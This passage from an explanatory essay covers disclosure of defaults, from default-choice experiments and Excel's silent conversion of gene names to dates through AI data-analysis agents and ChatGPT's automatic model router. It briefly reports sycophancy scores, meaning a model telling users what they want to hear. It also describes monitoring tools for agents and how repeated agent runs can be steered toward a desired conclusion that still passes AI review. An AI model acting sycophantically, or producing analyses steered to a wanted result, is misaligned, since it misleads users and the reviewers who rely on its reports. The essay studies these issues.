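The default was also far above what most students wanted to give. The average contribution across all groups was 2.63 euros, and only 12% of students gave exactly 8 euros. Even if everyone who gave 8 euros had been shown the default, about 85% of the students shown it entered their own amount instead. The default seems to have worked mainly by raising the amounts they entered. A notice might have a different effect on a traveller who accepts a hotel rate without thinking about it.

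### Asking people what they want

Steffel and colleagues had more success when they asked people to think about their preferences. Everyone in this experiment read the notice about the landlord's intention, and some then had to write down, for each amenity, why they might prefer the standard or the upgraded version. In a further experiment, everyone wrote such notes, either before or after choosing.

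| Average upgrades chosen, out of 14 | Included by default | Not included | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First experiment: notice only | 8.46 | 4.07 | 4.39 |
| First experiment: notice, then notes | 7.65 | 5.27 | 2.38 |
| Second experiment: notes after choosing | 7.22 | 3.73 | 3.49 |
| Second experiment: notes before choosing | 6.38 | 4.41 | 1.97 |

Writing first reduced the gap by a little under half in both experiments. People who had the upgrades gave up more of them, and people who lacked them added more. The total number chosen hardly changed, so the task had not simply turned people against the landlord's offer.

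The first experiment's statistics imply that about 400 people completed the version with only a notice and about 280 completed the version with notes, and the paper does not explain the difference. If impatient people gave up when they saw 14 blanks to fill in, those who remained may have been more careful from the start. The second experiment largely avoids this problem, because both groups had to write notes to finish and were nearly equal in size.

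The notes suggest why the method works. Among people who wrote after choosing, those who started with the upgrades gave reasons more favourable to upgrades than those who started without them. Among people who wrote beforehand, that difference was less than half as large, though the reduction fell just short of statistical significance. People learn from a notice that they are leaning one way, but answering the question makes them consider the other option before they settle. The traveller, for example, would have to say whether she would rather save money or be able to cancel, instead of just reading "We selected the non-refundable rate."

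Extra time alone did not have this effect. In a follow-up, Steffel and colleagues made some people take at least a minute to consider their preferences, and the gap stayed at about four upgrades. But in several experiments in *The Limits of Defaults* (White and colleagues, 2021), defaults had a clear advantage when people decided quickly and little or none when they took longer. Steffel's one-minute minimum may have been a weak test, since it raised the average response time only from 3.6 minutes to 4.1. Still, people who spent more than three minutes on the apartment were strongly influenced by the default, so taking longer does not always remove its effect.

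Fourteen notes are a lot of work for a tenant, and using an AI assistant that asked for reasons at every step would take longer than doing the job oneself. Questions make sense for the few choices where users' preferences differ and a wrong guess would have serious consequences. For the others, a notice is better because it takes users less effort, even if fewer people act on it.

### Notices that strengthen a default or cause distrust

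Disclosure can also make a default more effective. Paunov, Wänke and Vogel (2020), in *Combining defaults and transparency information to increase policy compliance*, describe research in which people followed defaults more often when they learned why they should. *Transparent by choice* (Paunov and colleagues, 2022) reports that people complied more with online defaults when whoever set them volunteered the purpose. This fits the idea that people read defaults as recommendations, because a recommendation is better when it comes with a reason.

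A notice of this kind discloses the default and also gives a reason to accept it. Paunov and colleagues themselves asked whether the explanation might have worked without any default. The finding is convenient for companies, which can be open about a default and sell more, but it is good for users only if the reason is a good one. A hotel site that says "We chose this rate to save you money" gives a true reason but leaves out the cancellation terms, which matter to a traveller whose plans may change.

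A 2023 conference poster by Chew reports a 343-person experiment on planning future medical care. People who learned of a default contrary to their own preference felt more reactance, or irritation at a threat to their freedom to choose, than people with no default. They were also more interested in learning how to record their own wishes, so distrust may have been useful. However, the comparison doesn't separate the effect of disclosing the default from the effect of the unwelcome default itself. Jachimowicz's review also cites work by Tannenbaum and colleagues, who found that defaults were less effective when people did not trust whoever had set them.

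### What a kept default leaves open

Suppose 95% of users keep a default. They may all have considered it, and 95% preferred it. Or perhaps only 20% considered it, three-quarters of those preferred it, and the 80% who never considered it left it alone. Users' final choices under that one default can't show which happened, because 95% keep it in both cases.

Researchers can learn more if they give a second group the opposite default. Let r be the share of people who review the choice and w the share of reviewers who want option A. If reviewers always pick what they want and the rest keep the default, then

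share with A when A is the default = r × w + (1 − r)

share with A when B is the default = r × w

The gap between the groups is 1 − r, the share of people who never reviewed the choice. In the example, option A would still get 95% under the opposite default if everyone had reviewed the choice, but 15% if only a fifth of people had.

The medical directives include a case close to the first kind. Besides the five treatments, the form asked for an overall goal of care. Among people who had not yet read the notice, 82% of those with the comfort default chose comfort, and so did 78% of those with the opposite default. This suggests that nearly all the people who kept the comfort default wanted comfort and were not just passively accepting it. A notice that changed none of their choices would not have failed.

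The formula fails when defaults also sway people who review their choices, as the apartment experiments suggest they do. A large gap may then mean either that people never considered the alternative or that the default biased how they judged it. To distinguish the two, experimenters need to ask people what they want before showing them any default, or test afterwards whether they remember the alternative.

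Another limit of all these experiments is that the default was in plain view. Even participants who got no notice could see the ticked answers or the list of upgrades, and they knew how to change them. The notices added an explanation of the default's influence. For a silent choice, disclosure would first have to tell the user that there was an alternative. A traveller who didn't know a refundable rate existed could well gain more from a notice than these participants did.

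None of the disclosure experiments described here used a default that an AI system had set or tailored to the individual. Such a default may look like a stronger recommendation, particularly if the notice says it is based on the user's past choices. It should also suit more people, so more of them would keep it for good reasons. A company would then need to randomly give some users a different default to find out how many were paying attention.

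## Data-analysis software that converts data and picks methods by itself

The participants in those experiments could see which options someone had selected for them, but biologists who put a list of genes into Microsoft Excel often see no sign that the program has changed it. Excel converts SEPT2, until recently the symbol of a human gene, to the date 2 September. Because scientists publish spreadsheets alongside their papers, researchers have counted how often everyone involved missed such changes.

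### Gene names that turn into dates

Excel automatically converts text that looks like a date or a number into one. MARCH1 becomes 1-Mar, and the identifier 2310009E13 becomes a very large number, because an E between digits can mean "times ten to the power of". According to Microsoft's *Set automatic data conversions*, this can happen when a user opens a plain-text file, types, pastes data, or runs a find-and-replace.

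Biologists first reported in 2004 that Excel was converting some gene names to dates and numbers. In *Gene name errors are widespread in the scientific literature*, Ziemann, Eren and El-Osta (2016) screened the Excel files that accompanied papers in 18 journals. Their program searched columns of gene symbols for dates and numbers, and they checked every suspect file by hand. Of 3,597 papers with gene lists, 704 (19.6%) contained converted names. In 166 of the 987 affected files, nothing else identified the genes, so readers could not recover the original names.

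In *Gene name errors* (2021), Abeysooriya, Soria and colleagues expected to find fewer errors after the attention the 2016 article got. They screened papers from 2014 to 2020 and found converted names in 3,436 of the 11,117 that had gene lists, or 30.9%. The figure is higher than in 2016 partly because they covered more journals and their program caught a type of error that the earlier one had missed. Excel stores a date as a count of days since 1900, so a biologist who sees that SEPT2 has become 2-Sep and changes the cell's format to text gets a five-digit number instead of the gene name.

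The yearly figures are more informative than the total because the method was the same throughout. The share of affected papers stayed between 28% and 33% every year. Of the individual files with gene lists, 19% had errors in 2014 and 23% did in 2020.

By then the HUGO Gene Nomenclature Committee (HGNC), which approves the names of human genes, had decided to rename the affected genes. According to HGNC's *Summer newsletter 2020* (2020), the committee first tried to publicise the relevant Excel settings, but realised it could never reach everybody who lists genes in Excel. Researchers who worked on these genes had mixed views about new names, and the committee consulted them several times. During 2019 it changed SEPT to SEPTIN, MARCH to MARCHF, MARC to MTARC, and DEC1 to DELEC1. It renamed 27 genes in all, according to *The importance of being the HGNC*, and the news attracted wide press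 coverage in 2020.

Errors were still appearing in June 2022. *Gene Updater*, which describes a tool for repairing damaged lists, reports date errors in 28 of 81 files (35%) with gene symbols published that month. The files came from journals chosen using a list of affected journals, so 35% is not a reliable estimate of the general rate. The tool repaired most of the files, but it could not always restore 1-Mar, because both MARC1 and MARCH1 turn into that date.

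### Why publicity did not stop it

A warning in a journal works only if it reaches each person before they handle a gene list. New students start every year, and many users with tens of thousands of genes in a file did not know that Excel was converting any of them. Even widespread knowledge may not be enough when several people handle the same file. Suppose five people in turn open and save a plain-text list in Excel, and each has a 90% chance of knowing how to protect it. The probability that the list stays intact is 0.9⁵ = 0.59, so about four in ten such lists would be damaged.

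Authors who do know about the problem have little to gain from checking. In the checking rule, p is high and c is a minute's work, since sorting the column brings any dates and numbers to the top. But L is small for the author, because a few wrong names in a supplementary table may not affect the paper's conclusions. Most of the loss falls on researchers who reuse the list later. Abeysooriya and colleagues consider the errors serious as a symptom of scientists' reliance on spreadsheets, where mistakes occur silently and are hard to audit.

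Advice about which software is safe to use also goes out of date. In 2016 Ziemann and colleagues found that Google Sheets left gene names alone and that LibreOffice, a free rival to Microsoft Office, converted them. In 2021 Abeysooriya and colleagues found the opposite.

Unlike publicity, renaming the genes helps people who have never heard of the problem. But it covers only the names somebody has changed. Abeysooriya and colleagues found 1,544 vulnerable gene names across 104 groups of organisms, and some human gene names are at risk only in certain languages. AGO2, for example, can become a date in August on a computer set to Italian or Spanish.

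Microsoft eventually let users switch the conversions off. *Control data conversions in Excel for Windows and Mac* (Fifadra, 2023) announced separate switches for dates, leading zeros, long numbers and scientific notation. When a user opens a plain-text file, Excel can also warn that it is about to convert data and offer to open the file once without converting it. Both the conversions and the warning are on by default, according to Microsoft's *Data import and analysis options in Excel*.

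This warning is better than a journal article because it appears just before the damage, and the user doesn't need to have heard of the problem. Excel moves to about level 5 in the levels of automation when it opens a file. But Microsoft describes no warning for typed or pasted text, so a biologist who pastes in a gene list is no better off unless she has found the switch. The switches also don't work while a macro (a small program that automates Excel) is running, and text with a hyphen or space, such as JAN-1, may still become a date. Several users complained below Fifadra's announcement that Excel kept converting their data with the switches off, although these are individual reports, not tests.

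### A penalty in the default settings

A date in a column of gene names looks wrong to anyone who finds it, but a hidden statistical setting is harder to catch because the result can look normal.

Scikit-learn is a free machine-learning library for the programming language Python. Its logistic regression tool estimates how the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a patient returns to hospital, depends on other variables. The tool's documentation page, *LogisticRegression*, notes that "regularization is applied by default". Regularization penalizes large coefficients, the numbers that describe how strongly each variable is related to the outcome. The penalty pulls them towards zero.

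The effect is easiest to see when a straight line relates one variable, x, to an outcome, y. Measure both from their averages, and write Sxx for the sum of x² and Sxy for the sum of x times y. Ordinary regression picks the slope b that makes the sum of squared errors, Σ(y − bx)², as small as possible. The answer is

b = Sxy / Sxx

A penalty of strength λ changes the quantity to be minimised to Σ(y − bx)² + λb². Setting its derivative to zero gives −2Sxy + 2bSxx + 2λb = 0, and therefore

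b = Sxy / (Sxx + λ)

With Sxy = 8 and Sxx = 10, the ordinary slope is 0.80. A penalty of 1 lowers it by about 9%, to 8/11, or 0.73. The same penalty can lower the slope by much more or much less in other data.

| Data | Ordinary slope | Slope with a penalty of 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original data (Sxy = 8, Sxx = 10) | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| 100 times as much similar data (Sxy = 800, Sxx = 1,000) | 0.80 | 0.80 |
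| Original data, with x in centimetres instead of millimetres (Sxy = 0.8, Sxx = 0.1) | 8.0 | 0.73 |

With plenty of data, the penalty hardly matters. The last row is more worrying because changing only the units gives a very different answer. The ordinary slope rises from 0.80 per millimetre to 8.0 per centimetre, which is the same relationship, but the penalised slope is now 91% too low. Logistic regression has no formula this simple, but its penalty also shrinks coefficients by an amount that depends on the units and the quantity of data.

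The default is sensible for many users, but the right choice depends on the user's purpose, which the code doesn't contain. A moderate penalty often improves predictions for new cases, especially when there are many variables and few cases. It also keeps the estimates finite when one variable perfectly separates the two outcomes. A hospital that wants to predict which patients will return may never need to change the default. But if an epidemiologist wants to know how strongly smoking is related to a disease, the penalty will tend to make her estimate too small.

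Scikit-learn's disclosure is at level 8, since anyone who looks up the information can find it. An epidemiologist used to the statistical language R, whose standard logistic regression applies no penalty, has little reason to look. The settings also change between versions. The current version has deprecated the "penalty" argument, and the development version replaces the strength setting C with alpha, though it still applies a penalty by default. An old tutorial on switching off the penalty may therefore no longer work.

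A line printed with the result would be more useful than a note in the documentation. If the analyst saw "Penalty of 1 applied; slope without it 0.80", she would know that there was a choice and how much it mattered in her case. She could ignore it if the two slopes were nearly equal. Computing the second slope takes almost no time here, though it could take a long time for a large model.

### Software that searches for a model

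Automated machine learning (AutoML) software chooses the method itself. The user supplies a table of data and specifies what to predict. The software tries many combinations of algorithms and settings, scores each on data held out from training, and returns the one that scores best. A single search can make hundreds of choices like scikit-learn's penalty.

Early researchers studied what would make people trust the model the software selected. For *Trust in AutoML*, Drozdal, Weisz and colleagues (2020) interviewed data scientists, ran a controlled experiment and had participants sort cards describing the information a tool might show. Showing more about the process increased trust, and participants ranked performance scores and charts as the most important information. In *ATMSeer*, Wang, Ming and colleagues (2019) addressed the problem that users who doubted the automatic result kept extending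 the search, hoping for a better one. Their tool, which they tested with 13 users, let people watch which algorithms the software was trying and narrow the search as it ran.

Drozdal's team defined trust as willingness to use a model. That willingness is important to measure for a product, but it isn't trust calibration, because a display that made people more willing to use a bad model would have counted as an improvement.

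The score that data scientists most wanted to see can also mislead them when the software has tried many models. Suppose it tries 100 models, each with a true accuracy of 80%, and scores each on 400 cases. Each score would have a standard error of 2 percentage points. If the scores varied independently, the best of the 100 would typically be about 85%. Scores on the same cases are correlated, so the exaggeration is usually smaller, but the best score still tends to be too high. A user needs to know how many models the software tried or, better, how the best one scored on cases not used in the search.

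### AI analysts that reach different conclusions

AutoML searches among options its designers listed in advance. An AI agent that writes its own analysis code can also choose which rows to drop, which variables to control for, and whether to combine several years of data or analyze them separately. The agent may choose differently from one run to the next, even when the user asks the same question with the same instructions.

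*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) measured how much this matters. Each agent received a dataset, a hypothesis and a definition of the quantity to estimate, while the researchers varied the underlying model and the prompt's wording. On all three datasets the estimated effects varied widely, and independent runs often reached opposite conclusions about whether the evidence supported the hypothesis. In *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), 150 agents built on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, tested six hypotheses about market quality on trading data for a single fund. Although the agents were trained to give the best response, they did not settle on a single method and disagreed much as human teams do.

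Human experts also disagree in their analyses. In a study by Breznau and colleagues, 73 teams tested one hypothesis about social policy on the same data and disagreed on whether the effect was positive or negative. Many research questions have no uniquely correct analysis, so disagreement between AI analysts doesn't prove that any of them made a mistake. But a human researcher knows which options she considered and can defend her choice, while someone who asks an agent for an answer gets a report based on choices she never considered.

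A reviewer, human or AI, can find every step in one report reasonable without learning that another reasonable report reached the opposite conclusion. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) describes a study by Bertran and colleagues, apparently the same work as *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, in which 86% of the agents' reports passed an independent AI review of their methods. The conclusions still varied among the methodologically sound runs.

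Running the analysis several times can reveal that the verdict depends on choices the agent made silently. Suppose 60% of an agent's runs would support a hypothesis and 40% would reject it. Two runs give different verdicts with probability 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48, and five runs include both verdicts with probability 1 − 0.6⁵ − 0.4⁵ = 0.91. A user can notice the difference without knowing any statistics or which choices to check. Repetition cannot reveal a choice that is the same in every run, such as a penalty set by a library they all use.

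Repeated runs also make it easier to cheat. Bertran and colleagues found that the choice of model and the persona in the prompt could steer the conclusions, even in sound runs. An analyst who wants a positive result could try different prompts until she gets one, then publish a report that passes review. Readers would need to know how many runs she made and the results of the others.

Listing the choices for the user is difficult. When Bertran's team sorted the agents' analyses with a fixed classification of analytical choices, about a third of the 1,120 items they recovered didn't fit. A standard disclosure form with boxes for missing data, control variables and so on would have the same problem. The agent would also have to identify choices the form's designers hadn't thought of, so its disclosure would still be at level 9.

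### Two interfaces for following an agent's analysis

Researchers have also tested screens that show an agent's choices as it works. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) introduces an Excel assistant called Pista. Before starting, Pista lists decisions the user may want to make, such as how to handle missing values. It then stops whenever it has changed data or formulas, or made a decision that affects later steps. At each stop, the user sees the formula, the cells it reads and an explanation, and can correct that step alone. Pista groups smaller operations into one step because people in an earlier trial found very fine steps tedious.

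Sixteen participants each did one task with Pista and one with a version that made all its changes at once and then summarised them. They found 2.12 issues per session with Pista and 1.75 with the other version, and completed 53% of the subtasks with Pista and 50% with the other version.

The first difference is 34 issues against 28 over 16 sessions. Sabouri and colleagues report no significance test for it, and one or two unusually alert participants could account for the gap. The count also includes issues that the tool itself flagged. Nobody planted a fixed number of errors, so participants may have found more issues because there were more to find. The success rates are just as uncertain. If a person's scores on the two tasks were unrelated, the true difference could be from about 30 points in Pista's favour to more than 20 points against it, so near-equal success in this sample doesn't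 show that the screens made no difference.

A study of sixteen people can reveal larger effects and show how disclosure can help. Participants explained what the agent had done significantly more fully after using Pista, making 4.38 relevant points on average compared with 2.94. One participant said the steps drew attention to a formatting decision they would not have thought to check. Five said the opening list flagged discrepancies they would have missed. But an experiment that gave each person one planted error would need nearly 400 people in each group to distinguish a 60% chance of catching it from a 50% chance.

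Pista also made people trust the agent more, and one participant said this made them feel less need to be thorough. Sabouri and colleagues consider the trust well founded because participants had watched the work and could inspect it. That may be true of the people who did inspect it. But only six of the 16 used the feature that displayed the formulas and data ranges, and the work participants trusted more was not measurably more accurate.

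Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested MUSE, an AI agent that monitors a data-analysis agent. MUSE summarises each stage of the analysis at five levels of detail, from a title down to the code, and attaches warnings to suspicious steps. In one example, the analysis agent deletes every row with a missing value, which removes early sales records that could still be useful. The user can ask MUSE why it raised the warning and choose a fix from a short list.

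Fifteen participants, in three groups of five, each did two prediction tasks. One group saw the agent's raw logs. Another saw layered summaries and the same kind of warnings, but had to find and fix problems without MUSE's repair tools.

| | Raw logs | Summaries and warnings | MUSE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks completed correctly | 5 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Average time per task | 26.2 minutes | 18.6 minutes | 17.0 minutes |
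| Average number of warnings fixed | No warnings shown | 0.8 | 2.8 |
| Average confidence in the result, out of 7 | 4.2 | 2.6 | 5.8 |

A gap at least as large as the one between five and nine completed tasks would arise by chance about one time in seven, even if the ten tasks in each group were independent. They weren't independent, because each person did two, and three people without much technical experience account for all five failures with raw logs. MUSE's small time advantage over the summaries was not statistically significant. The difference in warnings fixed was significant, which supports the modest conclusion that people fix more problems when they can make the repair with a click.

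Fixing more warnings did not lead to more correct results. If the averages are per participant, the MUSE group fixed about 14 of its 36 warnings and the summaries group about 4 of 39, yet both completed nine tasks in ten. Chen and colleagues counted any mistake in preparing the data, building the model or testing it as a failure. So either most of the unfixed warnings concerned harmless choices, or the experimenters missed some mistakes. If most were harmless, users could develop the same alert fatigue as doctors over longer use.

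People who saw warnings they could not easily fix were the least confident, although they were as accurate as the MUSE group and more accurate than the people with raw logs. Each group had only five people, so this result may be due to chance, but it is a reason not to judge such a screen by how confident its users feel.

More than half of the warnings (56%) concerned assumptions about the data that the agent had not verified. People mostly acted on warnings about methods with an obvious fix, such as testing a model on only one split of the data. Those led to seven requests for revision, while warnings about what the data meant led to two revisions and one question. Anyone can accept a suggestion to test the model again, but perhaps only the user knows whether a blank in a sales table means that the shop was closed or that somebody lost the record. A warning about "unverified assumptions"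 doesn't help her much, but she could probably answer if the software asked her what the blank meant.

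## Automatic model selection in ChatGPT

In Bertran and colleagues' experiment, the conclusion of an analysis could depend on which AI model ran it. Many people who use ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, never choose a model. From August 2025, software called a router chose one for each of their requests. OpenAI has since removed most of this automatic switching, but ChatGPT still switches models when some users reach a limit, and sometimes for safety.

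### What the router decided

OpenAI released GPT-5, a group of several models, on 7 August 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a fast model that answered most questions, a reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that picked between them. A reasoning model works through a problem at length before it replies, so it tends to be slower and more accurate.

The router selected a model based on the type of conversation, its complexity, whether the answer needed tools, and what the user had asked for. Writing "think hard about this" could get someone the reasoning model. OpenAI kept training the router on when users switched models manually, which answers they preferred, and whether the answers were correct. Once a user reached a usage limit, a smaller "mini" version of each model took over.

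These choices affected how often ChatGPT was right. OpenAI tested the models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, without letting them search the web.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fast model | 46% | 47% | 7% |
| Reasoning model | 55% | 40% | 5% |
| Mini reasoning model | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The mini model made the fewest mistakes because it often declined to answer, but it also gave the fewest correct answers. ChatGPT can normally search the web, which probably narrows these differences.

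A router can estimate from the wording how hard a question is, but it usually has little information about how much harm a mistake would do. If the traveller asks "Can I cancel this booking?", the question looks simple, but a wrong answer could cost her 100 dollars. She could ask ChatGPT to think hard, but only if she knows that this makes a difference.

Paying users could also select the reasoning model from a menu. But *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025) reports that many people assumed GPT-5 was a single model. ChatGPT did not clearly show which model had produced an answer. Three days after the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to change the interface "to indicate which model is working", according to LatestLY's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Announces Increasing Rate Limits for Reasoning*.

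### OpenAI's case for choosing automatically

Before GPT-5, ChatGPT's menu listed models such as GPT-4o, o3 and o4-mini-high. Goldman reports that Altman called the menu a "very confusing mess". According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025), users would no longer need to choose the "right" model for a task.

Altman also reported that the share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day rose from less than 1% before the launch to 7% afterwards. Among subscribers to Plus, which costs $20 a month, the share rose from 7% to 24%. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) took this as a sign that few people had used the old menu to switch from GPT-4o.

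Fast Company's *You're using ChatGPT all wrong* (2025) reported the figure for free users as the share who had ever queried a reasoning model before GPT-5. This is a stronger claim than Altman's figure, which was the share of users per day. If every free user had queried a reasoning model once every 200 days, the daily share would have been only 0.5%.

The figures are good evidence that most people kept the default on most days. They don't show that those people were worse off, since somebody who wants a recipe may not need a reasoning model. The later figures come from the first days after a heavily publicised launch, when many Plus subscribers were probably selecting the reasoning model themselves to try it out, so the whole increase can't be attributed to the router.

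### The first week

On the day GPT-5 launched, the older models disappeared from ChatGPT. Willison (2025) noted that there was no transition period and that conversations started with GPT-4o would now open in GPT-5. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes users who had lost workflows that depended on a particular model, and others who had grown attached to GPT-4o's personality.

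On 8 August, Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers. By 12 August, it was in the menu for all paying users, and he had promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, 15 days after announcing the date. It later decided to keep models for about 90 days after releasing a successor.

The router had also been faulty. Goldman reports that OpenAI said it had fixed buggy routing, but she does not say how many answers the fault affected. Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois whose lab studies routing, believed but could not confirm that GPT-5 sometimes sent parts of one request to different models, which could leave small contradictions in the answer. William Falcon, who runs the AI company Lightning AI, pointed out that outsiders could not be sure GPT-4 had worked without a router.

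OpenAI soon gave users three settings, as The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes* reports. Auto let the router choose the model, while Fast and Thinking left the choice to the user. Altman expected most people to want Auto. Users could also now see which model had written an answer by hovering over the "Regenerate" button.

This label is at level 8 of the disclosure scale because the user has to look for it. It helps someone who already suspects that a weaker model wrote a poor answer, but a person who thinks GPT-5 is one model has no reason to look.

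### Suspicions about cost

The Decoder reports that some users suspected the router's real purpose was to send expensive requests to cheaper models. They had some grounds. OpenAI had sharply cut paying customers' allowance of reasoning requests at launch, before raising it to 3,000 messages a week. Altman also openly cited computing cost as the reason for limiting another model, GPT-4.5, to the more expensive Pro plan. Platformer argued that people had no reason to trust a company to choose for them, because platforms push users to the cheapest option whenever they can.

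OpenAI's account of the router does not list cost among its signals, but a company can still save money by having the router treat fewer questions as hard. By Altman's figures, more free users were now getting the expensive model, which is evidence against cost-saving in their case. A subscriber who had sent everything to o3 could still have ended up with weaker models more often. Outsiders couldn't test either possibility directly because, as *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* notes, OpenAI had not published the router's architecture or training data.

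On 11 December 2025 OpenAI ended automatic switching to reasoning for free users and subscribers to Go, its cheapest paid plan. GPT-5.2 Instant, the fast model at the time, would answer their questions unless they selected Thinking. OpenAI said the change was meant "to maximize choice". Gizmodo's *OpenAI defaults free users to cheapest model to cut back on costs* presented it as a cost cut that OpenAI was betting people wouldn't notice. If Gizmodo was right, the router had been costing OpenAI extra on free accounts, whereas suspicious users had assumed in August that it saved the company money.

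OpenAI's explanation is also questionable. Free users could "still" choose Thinking, so the option wasn't new. The main change was to the default, and before the router, fewer than 1% of free users had switched from the default on a given day. If they returned to their earlier behaviour, roughly six in every 100 free users would have stopped getting a reasoning model on a typical day. OpenAI did not say in its announcement how the share of free users getting a reasoning model changed.

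The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* argued that people have learned to expect faster products to be better, and that OpenAI should teach them otherwise. But publicity alone may change little, as with Excel's conversion of gene names to dates.

### Sensitive conversations

OpenAI also used the router for safety. In its *Model Release Notes* entry of 3 October 2025, OpenAI wrote that it had been sending sensitive parts of conversations, such as those showing acute distress, to reasoning models, as it had described in a recent blog post. OpenAI then updated GPT-5 Instant, which it said now handled such questions as well as the reasoning model. It would send these conversations to GPT-5 Instant whenever the user had selected Auto or any non-reasoning model.

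This could override an explicit choice. Paying users could still select GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, but might get a reply from GPT-5 Instant. Some of them had chosen GPT-4o for these conversations. Platformer quotes one user who wrote in August that the model had helped with anxiety, depression and "some of the darkest periods of my life".

According to the October entry, ChatGPT would continue to tell users which model was active "when asked". This is level 8 again, and it suits this case badly because a person who has selected GPT-4o has less reason to ask than a person on Auto. The menu already seems to show which model is active. The pharmacist who entered the right start date for Lovenox was in a similar position when the software replaced that date.

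OpenAI had reason to move these conversations. In its tests of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5's fast model 0.052, where lower is better. This is a reason to switch models for someone in a crisis, but not to make the switch hard to see. One argument for discretion is that a message announcing that the system has detected distress could upset or embarrass the user. Labeling every answer with the model's name would avoid this because it wouldn't single anyone out. It would also help people the system had misjudged, such as a novelist working on a sad scene.

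OpenAI has handled other safety measures more openly. Its *ChatGPT release notes* describe software, introduced in January 2026, that estimates whether a user is under 18 and, if so, applies extra safeguards. Users can check whether the safeguards apply to them, and adults can remove them by verifying their age. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, comes with extra monitoring for signs that an agent has misinterpreted the user's instructions. If the monitoring detects any, ChatGPT may pause the conversation so the user can review what happened and decide how to continue.

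### How automatic switching ended for most users

OpenAI gradually replaced the router with a menu in which users set how much the model thinks.

| Date | Plans | Change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 11 December 2025 | Free and Go | Automatic switching to reasoning ends |
| 17 March 2026 | Plus, Pro and organisations | The menu offers Instant, Thinking and Pro, and automatic switching moves to a "Configure" screen |
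| 10 June 2026 | Plus and Pro | The menu offers levels such as Instant, Medium and High, and a setting controls whether Instant can switch to Medium |
| 14 September 2026 | Plus and Pro | Automatic switching from Instant to reasoning ends, but switching for safety continues |

Accounts differ on whether automatic switching was on by default in the March version. TechRadar's *ChatGPT just made it easier to pick the right model* says it was, while OpenAI's notes say it was on if the user's last chat had been set to Auto. The result would have been the same for many users. The Decoder's *OpenAI overhauls ChatGPT's model selection* says the new menu emphasised tiers over model names, and that users had to open a further list to choose a particular version.

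Ending automatic switching reduced the need for a label. If Instant never switches to Medium automatically, users can see from the menu how much thinking went into an answer. ChatGPT Business, the plan for companies, still has a setting that lets Instant use additional thinking automatically, so its users can't rely on the menu for this.

OpenAI can also change what a setting does without changing the menu. On 10 January 2026, it reduced the thinking time for two settings of GPT-5.2 Thinking because it had observed that users preferred faster responses. It also unintentionally reduced the thinking time for a third setting, Extended, which it restored on 4 February. For 25 days, people who had asked for more thinking got less than before. A label reading "GPT-5.2 Thinking, Extended" would have been accurate throughout but would not have revealed the change.

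Model names have also become harder to interpret. According to OpenAI's help page *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, "GPT-6" in the menu means GPT-6 Sol at every level from Instant to Extra High, but GPT-6 Astra at Pro. People who had selected "Latest" moved to GPT-6 automatically.

Free users have even less information about which model they are using. OpenAI's release notes for 7 October 2026 state that free and Go accounts would use GPT-6 Luna, in a rollout starting the next day. At the end of the month, the help page still listed their model as GPT-5.6 Luna. A gradual rollout may explain the difference, but a free user reading both pages could not tell which model was answering.

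A label on the answer would resolve this. The help page describes the menu, levels and limits in detail but does not mention a label. The label from August 2025 may still exist, but anyone relying on the help page would not know to look for it.

### When a limit changes the model

ChatGPT can also switch models when a user reaches a usage limit. In 2026 OpenAI introduced several mini models for this purpose, including GPT-5.3 Instant Mini in April and GPT-5.5 Instant Mini in July. It left both out of the menu because they served only as fallbacks, so users could get answers from a model they had never seen listed.

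The October help page describes a larger drop. Subscribers to the 200-dollar Pro plan who use up their weekly allowance of GPT-6 Pro are moved automatically to GPT-5.6 at the Medium level, an older model with less thinking. ChatGPT shows the allowance's reset time if it is available, so an attentive subscriber may realise that the model has changed. The page also explains how to select GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, a stronger substitute that some subscribers would presumably prefer if they knew about the switch.

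OpenAI's coding tool Codex has handled limits differently. In late 2025 it began offering to switch people to a smaller model when they had used 90% of their allowance for a five-hour period. This is level 5 on the scale, because the user decides before anything changes. A programmer could accept the smaller model for routine work or save the remaining allowance for a difficult problem. The offer interrupts the user, but only when an allowance is running out, so it is unlikely to cause much alert fatigue.

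Old conversations can change models as well. When OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 in March 2026, existing chats continued automatically on newer models. This is often convenient, but someone who returns to a long project after a month may find that the answers differ in style or quality without knowing why.

### Whether answers should name their model

One view is that the model is an implementation detail, like the server that handles a web page, and that a good system should match the model to the task so users don't have to deal with model names. Robert Nishihara, co-founder of the AI company Anyscale, told Goldman that a system of several models lets a company upgrade one part at a time without disrupting the rest. The low use of the old menu supports this view, since few people used it to select a reasoning model. Even people who read the names could not easily have told whether o3 or o4-mini-high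 suited their question.

The opposing view is that the choice affects quality too much to be hidden. On the SimpleQA questions, the reasoning model gave nine more correct answers per 100 than the fast one. If a user values the extra wait at 20 cents, the reasoning model is worth using when a correct answer is worth more than about 2.20 dollars to her. Many questions about money or health meet that threshold but few idle ones do, and the user usually knows which kind she is asking.

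Platformer argues that companies should give users control, and transparency where they can't offer control. It adds that people can learn from a label when they don't need the expensive model. Someone who sees that the ordinary model handled a complicated request well may choose it next time, so a label could save OpenAI money as well as reveal when it uses a cheaper model.

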